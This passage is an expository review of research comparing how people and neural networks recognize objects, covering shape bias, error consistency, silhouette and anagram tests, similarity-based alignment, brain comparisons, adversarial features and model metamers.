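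Making models much larger and training them on far more images has raised their shape bias without deliberate effort. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) introduced ViT-22B, which was trained on about four billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. One version that took images 384 pixels wide had a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any model at the time. In Jaini and colleagues' comparison on the model-vs-human benchmark, this version had an accuracy of 80% and a κ with people of 0.26. A much smaller vision transformer trained on 14 million images had a shape bias of 42%, an accuracy of 73% and a κ of 0.21.

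That comparison suggests that shape bias and human-like errors increase together, but CLIP doesn't fit the pattern. The version tested there had a shape bias of only 57% and a κ of 0.28, and the larger CLIP model from the blurring experiments had 60% and 0.28. The difference of 0.02 from ViT-22B is too small to mean much, and ViT-22B's higher accuracy also limited how far it could agree with people. But if a preference for shape were the main cause of human-like errors, ViT-22B's 30-point lead in shape bias should have produced a clearly higher κ.

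CLIP's shape bias can fall while its accuracy and κ rise. CLIP labels an image by finding the written description that fits it best. When Jaini and colleagues gave it one description per category, its shape bias was 80%, its accuracy was 55% and its κ was 0.26. When they combined 80 wordings for each category, without changing the part of the model that processes images, shape bias fell to 57%, while accuracy rose to 71% and κ to 0.28.

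The two measures can give different results because shape bias reflects how often an observer follows the shape, but not on which images. Suppose two observers each name the shape on 900 of 1,000 conflict images and the texture on the other 100. Both have a shape bias of 90%. If they never name the texture on the same image, they agree on 800 of the 1,000, which is slightly fewer than expected by chance, and κ is −0.11.

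The table compares each intervention with a more ordinary network from the same study. The studies used different networks and tests, so the sizes of the changes can't be compared between rows. A dash means the study didn't report the measure.

| Intervention | Shape bias | Robustness to degraded images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized photographs only | 22% → 81% | Better on noise, worse on blur; ImageNet-C error 76.7 → 77.3 | – |
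| Stylized and ordinary photographs | – | ImageNet-C error 76.7 → 69.3 | – |
| Edge maps | 22% → 75% | Accuracy 64.7% → 62.0% | – |
| Strongest adversarial training | Higher, no figure given | Accuracy 54.5% → 50.1% | 0.18 → 0.24 |
| Developmental visual diet, middle version | 34% → 83% | About twice the accuracy under severe noise, blur and weather | – |
| CATDiet followed by standard training | Up by 0.1 to 9.3 points on a different scale | Error on damaged video frames down by 3.6 to 11.4 points | – |
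| Wider pooling | – | – | – |
| Larger model and more images (ViT-22B) | 42% → 87% | Accuracy 73% → 80% | 0.21 → 0.26 |

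## Whether models that use shape judge objects as people do

A model with a high shape bias may still not use shape as people do. It could recognize a cat from one ear and ignore how the ear relates to the rest of the body. It could also rely on shape for a different reason, or tolerate more or less change in shape than people do before it stops classifying the object as a cat.

### Moving the parts and roughening the edges

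Silhouettes contain no texture, so a network that recognizes one must be using some aspect of its shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried to find out which. They showed VGG-19 a set of 40 black silhouettes on a white background, and for 20 of them the right name was among its five most probable answers. Some of the mistakes suggested that the network was relying on small pieces of outline. For example, its answers for a bear drawn with mostly straight edges included "warplane" and "stretcher". Changing the silhouettes to white on black left the outlines identical but reduced the number recognized to seven.

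Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognize: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. They made one version of each by rearranging its parts while keeping most of the edges intact. They made another by keeping the overall outline but giving it a sawtooth edge. Ten people saw the first set and another ten saw the second, and all wrote down what they thought each object was.

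| Change to the silhouette | VGG-19, right name in top five | People, one-second view | People, unlimited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Edges made jagged | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

People needed the overall arrangement and could ignore the rough edges, while the network did the opposite. This contrast comes from only six objects and one network, and the scoring favoured the network by giving it five guesses. Some people also recognized parts of the rearranged objects. One saw "some pieces of a broken guitar" in the violin, and all of them remarked that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of their categories. People may therefore have scored low partly because they judged that rearranged violin parts don't make a violin.

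The jagged edges also added misleading evidence. VGG-19 often classified the images as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, so it seems to have processed the sawtooth pattern as fur. This shows that local edges could override the outline, but not that the network had no information about it.

People had far less trouble with Burgert and colleagues' shuffled photographs than with silhouettes whose parts had been moved. The photographs still contained colour, texture and many intact parts. A silhouette has only its outline, so moving its parts removes most of what a person could use to recognize the object.

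Baker and James Elder made a subtler change in 2022 by cutting silhouettes across the middle, flipping the lower half from left to right and rejoining the halves. York University's *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) calls the results "Frankensteins". These images confused people but not the CNNs, which suggests that the networks were insensitive to how the halves fitted together. The method doesn't work on symmetrical objects, because flipping half of one changes nothing.

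Silhouettes also leave out shading, which helps people see an object's depth. For *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) made 120,000 images of objects with swapped textures, seen from many angles, with and without shading and shadows. People were much better than any network at naming the shape, though shading narrowed the gap. It helped people mainly with unusual views and networks mainly with typical ones. The researchers argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. Alternatively, people may have had little room to improve on typical views, and networks may have done too badly on unusual views for shading to help.

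### Two objects from the same pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* describes a test that uses pairs of pictures generated by a diffusion model. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because the colours and the textures within the pieces are the same, an observer can tell the pictures apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

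There were 72 pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model earned credit for a pair only if it recognized both pictures:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

An observer who guesses at random gets 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs right, or about 1.2%. An observer who looks only at the pieces gives both pictures the same label and so scores zero. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a model gets worse at recognizing textures.

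| Model | How it learned | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP, G/14 | Images with text | 77.8 |
| DINOv2, B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7 |
| BagNets, three versions | Labelled images | 1.4 to 5.5 |

The best of the 86 models approached the score of people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. Because a pair counts only if both answers are right, the score exaggerates differences in accuracy on individual pictures. If errors on the two pictures were unrelated, ResNet-50 would have recognized about 41% of the pictures and SigLIP about 88%.

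Training on stylized photographs, adversarial training, and letting only the most active units pass on their responses all raise shape bias, but they hardly affected the score. Across all the models tested, shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the score. A network can evidently learn to follow shape in cue conflict images without learning much about how an object's parts fit together.

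Architecture alone doesn't explain which models passed. The SigLIP model and the ordinary vision transformer have the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), yet their scores differ by 54 points. They were trained with different methods and on different images. The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, so a model trained on many paintings may classify them more accurately, and part of ResNet-50's low score could come from the unfamiliar style. Testing the models on paintings of the same animals that aren't made from shared pieces would help separate these explanations.

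To see how one successful model, DINOv2, used the arrangement, the researchers restricted which patches could exchange information, one layer at a time. The model divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. The score collapsed when each patch could use information only from others within one or two steps, especially if the restriction was in the middle layers. It hardly changed when patches could use information only from those farther away. The ordinary vision transformer depended less on distant patches.

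Patches that count as "farther away" here can still be quite close. Each puzzle piece is about four and a half patches wide, so two patches more than two steps apart may belong to the same piece. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs to combine information beyond a patch's immediate neighbours, but not that it combines information from the whole animal. The BagNets' near-chance scores rule out a solution based on tiny features where two pieces meet, since even the largest BagNet patches are 33 pixels wide. But the scores don't show that a model needs the complete outline. Regions of 100 pixels could include parts of several adjoining pieces, and a model that used them might do much better without the complete outline.

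Models with high and low scores on this test differed in their internal representations, not only in their labels. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made from the same pieces produced similar activity even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same animal began to produce more similar activity, and by the end shared pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, whether two pictures shared pieces had a larger effect than whether they showed the same animal, even in the last layer.

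Models that did well on the anagrams also tended to be more robust to noise (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias) and to rely more on the object than on its background (0.76, against 0.32). Anagram performance therefore predicts these two human abilities better than shape bias does. But many of the best models were also trained on larger and more varied datasets, which could have improved all of these abilities separately.

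### The same preference for different reasons

Human vision is especially sensitive to relations between an object's parts, such as whether one part is above or beside another. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human shape representations are not an emergent property of learning to classify objects*, tested whether this sensitivity comes from learning to name things. They altered objects by controlled amounts, changing the relations between parts in some cases but not others. The number of changed relations best predicted how different the objects seemed to people. CNNs responded about equally to every kind of change. Training the networks on objects that could be told apart only by a relation between their parts didn't make them more sensitive to relations in general.

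If learning to classify objects doesn't produce human sensitivity to relations, it may not produce people's preference for shape either. A 2022 experiment tested this by teaching people and CNNs new categories of unfamiliar objects. Some features other than shape predicted the category at least as well as shape did. A learner with no prior preferences should use whichever features predict best.

People mostly used shape and overlooked many of the other features, even when those were more reliable. When several features predicted the category, people learned to use only one. When the objects had no distinctive shape or other global feature, people failed to learn the categories at all. The CNNs relied more on the other features than on shape, and this reliance grew as those features became more predictive.

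Networks that earlier training had biased toward shape behaved the same way. They did so even when the researchers froze the networks' convolutional layers, so that learning the new categories could change only how the networks used their existing features. The earlier training had therefore left non-shape features in place, and the networks used them again as soon as they became useful. This fits Mummadi and colleagues' finding that a network can switch between relying on texture and relying on shape without changing its filters.

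The researchers conclude that people's preference for shape comes from constraints on how they learn, whereas a CNN's reflects the statistics of its training images. The experiment supports the claim that people's preference is harder to change, but it can't show that people are born with it. The participants had always lived in a world where shape is a good guide to what things are called, and they may have learned in childhood to ignore most alternatives. Either way, a person and a network with the same shape bias can behave differently in a new environment. The person is likely to keep using shape, while the network may switch to any cue that works better.

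### Where one category becomes another

Two observers who agree on every clear picture of a duck and a rabbit may still disagree about the pictures in between. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compared people with eight ImageNet classifiers on such pictures. They converted the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" into the lists of numbers that an image generator uses as instructions, then mixed the two lists:

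mixture = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

They generated 300 pictures, with α between 0.3 and 0.7. People had to answer "duck" or "rabbit". For each classifier, the researchers combined the probabilities of the relevant ImageNet classes and simulated answers by drawing "duck" or "rabbit" at random according to those probabilities. They then fitted the same S-shaped curve to the answers of both:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

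The boundary α₀ is the mixture at which the observer is equally likely to give either answer, and β measures how abruptly the answers change around it. An observer with a boundary at 0.4, for example, leans towards "rabbit", because a mixture with only 40% rabbit makes both answers equally likely.

People's boundary was close to 0.5, while the classifiers leaned more towards "rabbit". Most classifiers also switched more abruptly from one answer to the other. The results were similar for mixtures of elephants and rabbits, though the classifiers' boundaries were closer to the middle. Vision transformers, CNNs and the brain-inspired CORnet had broadly similar boundaries, so architecture made little difference to how closely a model matched people.

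A mixture of 0.5 is halfway between a duck and a rabbit only in the numbers that guide the image generator, so a boundary at 0.5 is no more correct than one at 0.4. People and classifiers differ wherever the true middle lies, but the cause is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suggest the classifiers' training or some peculiarity of the generated images. The choice of ImageNet classes that count as "duck" or "rabbit" could also move a classifier's boundary. A classifier's answers change more sharply than people's, but this may not reflect a more clear-cut concept, since people get tired and don't always give the same answer to the same picture.

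A simpler case is the Japanese characters ソ (so) and ン (n), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. Haraguchi (2026), in *Shape vs. Context*, used a neural network to produce 15 steps from one to the other in each of ten fonts. Thirty people and two chatbots, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose between the two readings. Each chatbot saw every image ten times.

People's answers shifted smoothly from *so* to *n* and were nearly unanimous at the end of the series. Gemini's followed the same trend but never became as consistent. GPT-5.1's answers moved towards *n* and then back towards *so* at the last step, where the character looked most like an *n*. Because people found that last character clear, the experiment shows the chatbots failing to recognize a fairly plain shape as well as disagreeing with people about ambiguous ones.

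Haraguchi also placed an ambiguous character, which could be read as *n* or *so*, inside words. In isolation, people read it as *n* about half the time, Gemini did so in about 40% of its answers, and GPT-5.1 never did. Inside a word such as ワイン ("wine"), where only *n* makes sense, both chatbots mostly chose *n*, Gemini almost always. People still sometimes read it as *so*.

Other words contained a second, unambiguous *so* or *n*. This clue brought both chatbots' answers close to people's when the word required *so*, but both still differed from people when it required *n*, although GPT-5.1 chose *n* about as often as people did. Context can therefore hide a difference in how an observer reads the shape itself. A chatbot that transcribes ordinary words correctly may be inferring some of the characters from the word.

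### How far a new word extends

Duck-or-rabbit tests force an observer to choose between two labels, so they can't show when the observer would stop using either. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would you still call this Dax?* by giving objects invented names and then altering the objects.

The researchers used an image generator to create pictures of 90 things. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair; 30 were combinations, such as a lion with bird feathers; and 30 resembled nothing that exists. Even the familiar things got new names, so a chair might be called a "blomwich". The researchers then altered each picture in 11 ways and in up to 20 steps. The changes included adding or removing parts, deforming the shape, and changing the texture, colour, background or drawing style.

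In the comparison with people, thirty participants saw original pictures with their new names, each next to an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. They gave 2,400 ratings on 800 pairs. Five vision-language models received the same question: GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models.

People and models largely agreed about which changes matter. Adding or removing parts and deforming the shape lowered ratings most, while changing texture and colour lowered them less. The correlation between human and model ratings ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the type of change. Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because any observer who notices that later steps look less like the original will rate them lower.

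The models kept applying the word to altered objects much more than people did. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3, on a scale where 4 is neutral, so they no longer thought the word fitted. Most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. People and models thus both seem to favour shape in deciding what a new word applies to, but they differ in how much change in shape they accept.

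Part of this difference may come from a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues showed one of the open models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects and asked whether the two could have the same name. The model most often gave a rating of 3, but it gave a 6 in 30% of cases. A model that accepts the same name for two unrelated objects may not be applying a firm concept of the new word, and its high ratings for altered objects are weaker evidence of what it has learned.

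By the last step, people also rated altered novel objects about two points lower than altered familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly depended on familiarity. Tür and colleagues relate this to psychological essentialism, the theory that people think of categories as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. A simpler explanation is that people know how much chairs vary. They have seen chairs without arms or backs, but they have seen only one example of a new object, so they can't tell which of its parts are optional. If so, the models, which have also seen many chairs, didn't use that knowledge when the chair had a new name.

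The image generator also made some mistakes. When the researchers checked 100 of the more complex alterations, 18% were faulty or not what they wanted. Such errors affect people and models alike, so they can't easily explain why the models gave higher ratings.

### Learning from similarity judgments

Training a network to rely on shape teaches it one cue that people use. A more direct method is to train it on people's judgments of which things are alike, without specifying the cue. Researchers often collect these judgments with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that is least like the other two.

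A model can do the same task without producing any labels. It represents each picture as a list of numbers, from which the experimenter calculates the similarity *s* of every pair. The most similar pair belongs together and the third picture is the odd one out. To allow for uncertainty, the experimenter can convert the similarities into probabilities. For pictures *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability that *c* is the odd one out is

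exp(*s*(*a*,*b*)) / [exp(*s*(*a*,*b*)) + exp(*s*(*a*,*c*)) + exp(*s*(*b*,*c*))]

Suppose three pictures show a house cat, a tiger and a striped cushion. A model that mainly represents surface patterns would group the tiger with the cushion, while most people would group the two animals. The model might still label all three correctly.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used this task to change models. They argue that people organize knowledge in a hierarchy, from fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, to broad ones, such as between living and non-living things. Vision models often represent the fine distinctions well but miss some of the broader ones.

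Human judgments are too expensive to collect for millions of pictures, so the researchers first trained a teacher model to imitate people's choices. They used it to generate judgments for a much larger set of pictures, then adjusted existing vision models to match those judgments. The adjusted models came closer to people on a range of similarity tasks, including new ones that covered several levels of the hierarchy. Their uncertainty also came closer to people's, with less confidence in the choices on which people disagreed. Several other abilities improved too, including accuracy on pictures unlike those in the training set.

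An advantage of this method over stylized training is that similarity judgments can preserve people's knowledge of when texture is informative, for instance in telling a leopard from a lion. Stylized training teaches a network that texture is unreliable everywhere. However, this method can only pass on what the teacher model has learned, and any errors the teacher makes in predicting people's judgments will spread to the other models. A model could also match people's judgment that a cat resembles a tiger more than a cushion and still fail to recognize blurred cats that people recognize, because the judgments concern clear pictures.

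### Matching the brain through texture

Researchers also compare representations directly, by testing how well a network's internal activity predicts the brain's responses to the same pictures. Networks predict these responses well at many stages of the visual system, and many scientists have taken this as evidence that brains and networks recognize objects in similar ways. But *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) points out that networks with higher recognition accuracy don't reliably predict brain activity better. The preprint attributes the match to texture-like representations that brains and networks share, not to a shared representation of overall form.

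A texture-like representation records which features are present but little about where they are. It would respond similarly to a photograph of a cat and a jumble of the same fur, whiskers and edges. Experimenters can test for this by recording brain activity while people look at photographs, synthetic textures made to match them, and the objects without their backgrounds. If a network predicts the brain's response to a photograph no better than is possible from the matching texture alone, its success is little evidence of how the network or the brain represents form.

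Results from monkeys also suggest that the brain's visual system represents a good deal of texture. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of rhesus macaques, a late stage in the object-recognition pathway. The monkeys saw unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Activity in this region favoured texture, although people rely mainly on shape when they name objects.

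These two facts are compatible if later stages of processing give more weight to information about shape. Hermann and colleagues' networks showed the opposite pattern, because their activity contained information about shape that had little effect on their labels. So a network could match this part of the brain closely and still choose different labels from people. Brain activity also reflects more than texture. Electrical recordings from the scalp have detected, at the back of the head, a brief response to local shape and, over the right temporal lobe, a longer response to the arrangement of parts. A network that predicts only the first response would lack the sensitivity to arrangement that people showed with the rearranged silhouettes.

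## From different failures to different concepts: does the inference hold?

The comparisons between people and models invite an argument with three steps:

1. People and models fail on different degraded images.
2. The best explanation is that they use different evidence to recognize objects.
3. Observers who use different evidence for a category have different concepts of it.

Measurements of error consistency support the claim that people and models fail differently on most kinds of degraded images, although the strongest models now agree with people on silhouettes about as well as people agree with each other. Whether different failures imply different concepts depends on what "concept" means.

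A concept usually doesn't include the mistakes made in applying it, so it isn't simply the set of things that get a label. A person and a model that apply "cat" to different pictures may therefore still share the concept. Someone who mistakes a blurred cat for a dog will change the answer on seeing the sharp photograph, because their concept of a cat already covered that animal. People also disagree with each other about degraded images (their average κ on the model-vs-human benchmark was 0.43), and nobody concludes from this that each person has a different concept of a cat.

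If a concept is the evidence an observer uses to choose a label, then different evidence means different concepts by definition, and the argument depends on whether different failures really come from different evidence. But this definition needs a limit, because we can recognize a friend by face in the street and by voice on the phone without having two concepts of the friend. A difference in concept is more plausible when two observers have the same evidence available but use different parts of it to choose the label.

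If a concept is an internal representation, the last step doesn't follow, because two networks could represent shape and texture in the same way but weight them differently when choosing a label.

### One rule, two kinds of eyesight

Suppose Ana and Ben sort 100 pictures of horses and zebras. Both follow the same rule, calling a horse-shaped animal a zebra if it has stripes and a horse if it doesn't. Ana has sharp sight, while Ben sees everything slightly blurred.

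In 60 pictures the animal is close to the camera, and both answer correctly. Another 20 show zebras so far away that Ben's blur merges their stripes into grey. He calls them horses, while Ana gets them right. The last 20 show horses behind thin lines of electronic interference. Ana takes the lines for stripes and answers "zebra", but Ben's blur averages the lines away, so he answers correctly.

Both score 80%, and they agree on 60 pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so κ is (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or −0.25. Ana and Ben use the same rule, yet their errors coincide less often than they would by chance. Each also recognizes animals that the other misses, which would normally suggest different strategies. If Ana puts on glasses that blur her sight as much as Ben's, they agree on every picture and κ rises to 1.

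Blurring CLIP's input was a similar experiment, and it closed more than half of the gap in κ between CLIP and people. The analogy isn't perfect, because Ana and Ben had their rule before they saw the pictures, whereas a network trained on sharp images can learn to depend on details that people miss in a short glance. A difference in input may therefore lead to a difference in the concept learned.

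### Rival explanations

Eyesight is one of four explanations that compete with a difference in concepts. Each makes a prediction that experimenters can test.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | Would the concepts differ? |
|---|---|---|
| People and the model receive different input | Filtering the model's images as the eye does removes the gap without retraining | No |
| The model has seen less of this damage | Training on the damage removes the gap, and unfamiliar damage brings it back | Not necessarily |
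| The model has human-like features but gives them little weight | Changing the weights removes the gap while the features stay the same | In the deciding evidence, but hardly in the representation |
| The test treats people and the model differently | Equal viewing conditions, answer options and instructions remove the gap | No |
| People and the model have different concepts | The gap remains after all these changes | Yes, in at least one sense |

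Different exposure is only sometimes a rival explanation to different concepts. A person who has never seen fog may misname animals in it and still know what a cat is. But the network that recognized wolves by the snow behind them learned to do so from its training photographs, so in that case exposure explains how it came to have a different concept.

Exposure cannot explain all of people's success with unusual pictures either. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1962 finding that infants can recognize line drawings the first time they see any. It also cites the networks that ignored shape when learning new categories, even after earlier training had given them a preference for it. If people differed from networks only in having a history of relying on shape, that training should have made more difference.

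Networks may have human-like features but give them too little weight. Some direct evidence supports this, because retuning a network's normalisation layers made it classify images by shape much more often while its filters stayed the same. Whether this counts against a difference in concepts depends on what "concept" means. Before the retuning, texture decided the network's labels more often than it decides people's, so the network's concept relied on different evidence even if the features were much the same.

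Different failures are evidence for different concepts only to the extent that they are more likely with different concepts than with shared ones. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before × P(different failures | different concepts) / P(different failures | shared concept)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a human and a model are equally likely to have different concepts or a shared one. Different concepts would produce different failures 90% of the time. A shared concept would also produce them 60% of the time, because the eye blurs the images and the model has never seen such damage. Finding different failures would then raise the probability that the concepts differ from 50% to only 60%. If the experimenter gives both observers the same blur and uses only damage familiar to both, a shared concept might produce different failures just 10%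 of the time. The same finding would then raise the probability that the concepts differ to 90%. This is why a small experiment with good controls can be more informative than a large one without them.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a failure reflects missing knowledge or an obstacle to showing it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but may just have poor control of their hands. When babies watch puppet shows instead, they look longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

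A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to English. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

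Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. Experimenters can give machines human limits, give people machine limits, or choose a suitable version of the task for each. One study gave networks a human limit by placing a model of the retina in front of them. The researchers then searched for changes to a cat photograph that would make several such networks answer "dog". The successful changes added dog-like features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to answer "dog". Part of the usual difference between people and networks on adversarial images therefore comes from what each can see.

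ImageNet networks confidently assign labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look meaningless to people. A network has to choose one of its labels, whereas a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same limit by making them choose from ImageNet labels, people agreed with the networks more often than they would by chance. Bowers and colleagues dispute what this means, citing later experiments as evidence that people and networks process such images differently.

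Firestone also treats training on stylized images as evidence about competence, since it showed that CNNs could classify by shape once their training required it. That result shows that CNNs can learn to use shape, but not that they already knew how. Firestone's own example of missing competence is an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin. If that person took lessons and became fluent, we wouldn't say they had known Mandarin from the start. Retraining only a few of a network's parameters is better evidence of existing competence than retraining all of them, because less of the result can come from new learning.

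Some human-machine differences survived Firestone's tests. In a 2018 study, nine CNNs performed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Differences in eyesight or a restricted choice of labels can't easily explain this gap. Other researchers later reported networks that succeeded, but Bowers and colleagues note that the test images closely resembled the training images and that networks failed when the shapes looked different from those in training. These studies date from 2022 or earlier and don't cover current multimodal models. They also test a relation between shapes, so they can't show what a network has learned about a category such as cats.

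Experimenters can also be unfair by scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, which Buckner (2019) calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. In the damaged-image experiments, they can avoid this by comparing models with the responses people actually gave, including mistakes and disagreements between people.

### Are networks poor models of human vision?

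Bowers and colleagues argue that current networks and people recognize objects in very different ways. Much of their case is about the opposite inference, from similar performance to similar processing.

An experiment they describe shows how that inference can fail. The researchers added small patches of pixels to training photographs so that a patch's position gave away the category, and a network learned to classify the pictures by the patches. They then used recordings from monkeys to check whether pictures that produced similar activity in the network also did so in the inferior temporal cortex. With some arrangements of the patches, the match was as close as for a network trained on unaltered photographs. A good match with the brain is therefore weak evidence for shared concepts in any of the three senses.

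Bowers and colleagues prefer controlled experiments, which change one property of an image at a time to test a hypothesis about how vision works. They list many such experiments in which networks differed from people. For example, networks misclassified adversarial images, relied on texture and local shape, were insensitive to the relations between parts, and recognized degraded images poorly.

This variety makes the case stronger than any one experiment could. Different viewing times might explain a gap on blurred photographs, but they don't explain why networks fail to use the relations between parts. But the experiments aren't independent, because many tested similar CNNs trained on ImageNet. A single cause, such as a poor choice of training images, could explain several of the differences.

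In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept many of the differences but call them a "snapshot in time", pointing to the progress networks had already made on distorted images, error patterns and shape bias. They also object that rival theories of human vision can't take a photograph as input and name what is in it, which makes those theories harder to test. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) similarly call networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognize objects.

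In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. They object to considering only models that can process photographs, because simpler models can explain findings that current networks can't. They also think it is far from certain that better training will make networks converge on human solutions.

The two sides disagree mainly about future networks. Both accept that the networks of the time relied too much on local features, which matters more for the inference from failures to concepts. Even if a later network prefers shape, an earlier one that prefers texture still uses different evidence from people.

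### Where people and networks look

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agree that the mismatch is real but attribute it more to training images and objectives than to architecture. Their evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people teach a network to recognize an object by highlighting the most useful parts of a picture. Players mostly chose the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. For a picture of a hare, they chose the head, while a vision transformer relied on background features such as the grass.

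This is more direct evidence about step 2 than a difference in errors, because the pictures were ordinary photographs that networks usually label correctly. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared the players' choices with maps of the pixels each network's answer was most sensitive to. The match improved as networks became more accurate, up to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose maps accounted for about half of the variation in the human maps. Among networks more accurate than that one, the match fell steeply.

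Linsley and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they used networks to predict neural activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. On one benchmark, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then got worse. EVA-02, a 2023 model that beats people on ImageNet, predicted this activity about as well as a small network from 2019.

Both findings suggest that the most accurate models increasingly use evidence that people don't, but neither proves it. The human maps show which parts people consider useful, while the network maps show where a tiny change would most affect the answer. If a model can recognize a hare equally well from its ears, eyes or feet, a small change to any one of them may have little effect, even though the model uses all three. Bowers and colleagues' criticism also applies to the brain comparison. If a high score can arise without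 shared processing, a drop in the score may not mean that processing has diverged.

When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to match the human maps as well as the labels, the networks classified images more like people do and predicted the neurons' responses better. So these networks can learn to use more human-like evidence, and the difference isn't built into their design.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

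In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can recognize categories from patterns invisible to people. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog too slightly for people to notice, but enough that a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this across a dataset, so the training images looked mislabelled to people.

New networks trained only on these images still did well on unaltered photographs. So the faint patterns must occur in real photographs of cats, or learning them wouldn't have helped. Networks with other architectures could learn from the patterns too, so they weren't peculiar to one network.

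Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are in a sense a human phenomenon. The faint pattern and the ears both predict the label "cat" in training, so the pattern is as good a basis for the network's answer as the ears are. People find the answer absurd because they can't see the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues argued that developers who want models to use only the features people use will have to build human assumptions into the training.

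This experiment supports the claim that people and networks use different evidence, even for clear photographs on which they agree. It is less clear whether they differ in their concepts or only in what they can see. Firestone points out that some adversarial changes are too small to alter a single pixel on an ordinary display. If people could see the patterns, they might learn to use them too. But people can see fur and still go by shape when the two conflict, so better eyesight alone wouldn't necessarily make them use every pattern that predicts the label.

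### Images that produce the same activity

Different errors tell us little about representation, because many kinds of internal processing could produce them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested representations more directly in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made pairs of images that differ physically but produce almost the same activity at one stage of a network. Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for stimuli that differ physically but look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same yellow.

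To make a model metamer, the researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at one stage of a network. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activity. Each stage in these networks receives input only from the stage before it, so the activity at all later stages matched too. The network also had to give both images the same label. People then saw each metamer briefly and tried to assign it to one of the usual 16 categories.

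If the network ignores only the differences that people ignore, people should recognize a metamer of a cat photograph as a cat. They usually could when the metamer matched the photograph at an early stage of the network, because it still looked much like the photograph. With metamers matched at the last stages, people's accuracy fell close to chance for all ten standard networks tested. Many of these metamers looked like noise. Sound recognition networks gave similar results with spoken words.

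The restricted choice of labels can't explain this, because the network's internal activity was also almost the same as for a real cat. By the last stage, the network had lost whatever distinguished the two images. Feather and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained without labels.

Reliance on texture doesn't explain why people struggle to recognize metamers either, because the metamers of networks trained on stylized images were just as hard to recognize. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognize. So did changing AlexNet to reduce the distortions that arise when a network shrinks an image without smoothing it, though mainly for metamers from the middle stages. People still recognized metamers from the late stages of every network tested less well than natural images.

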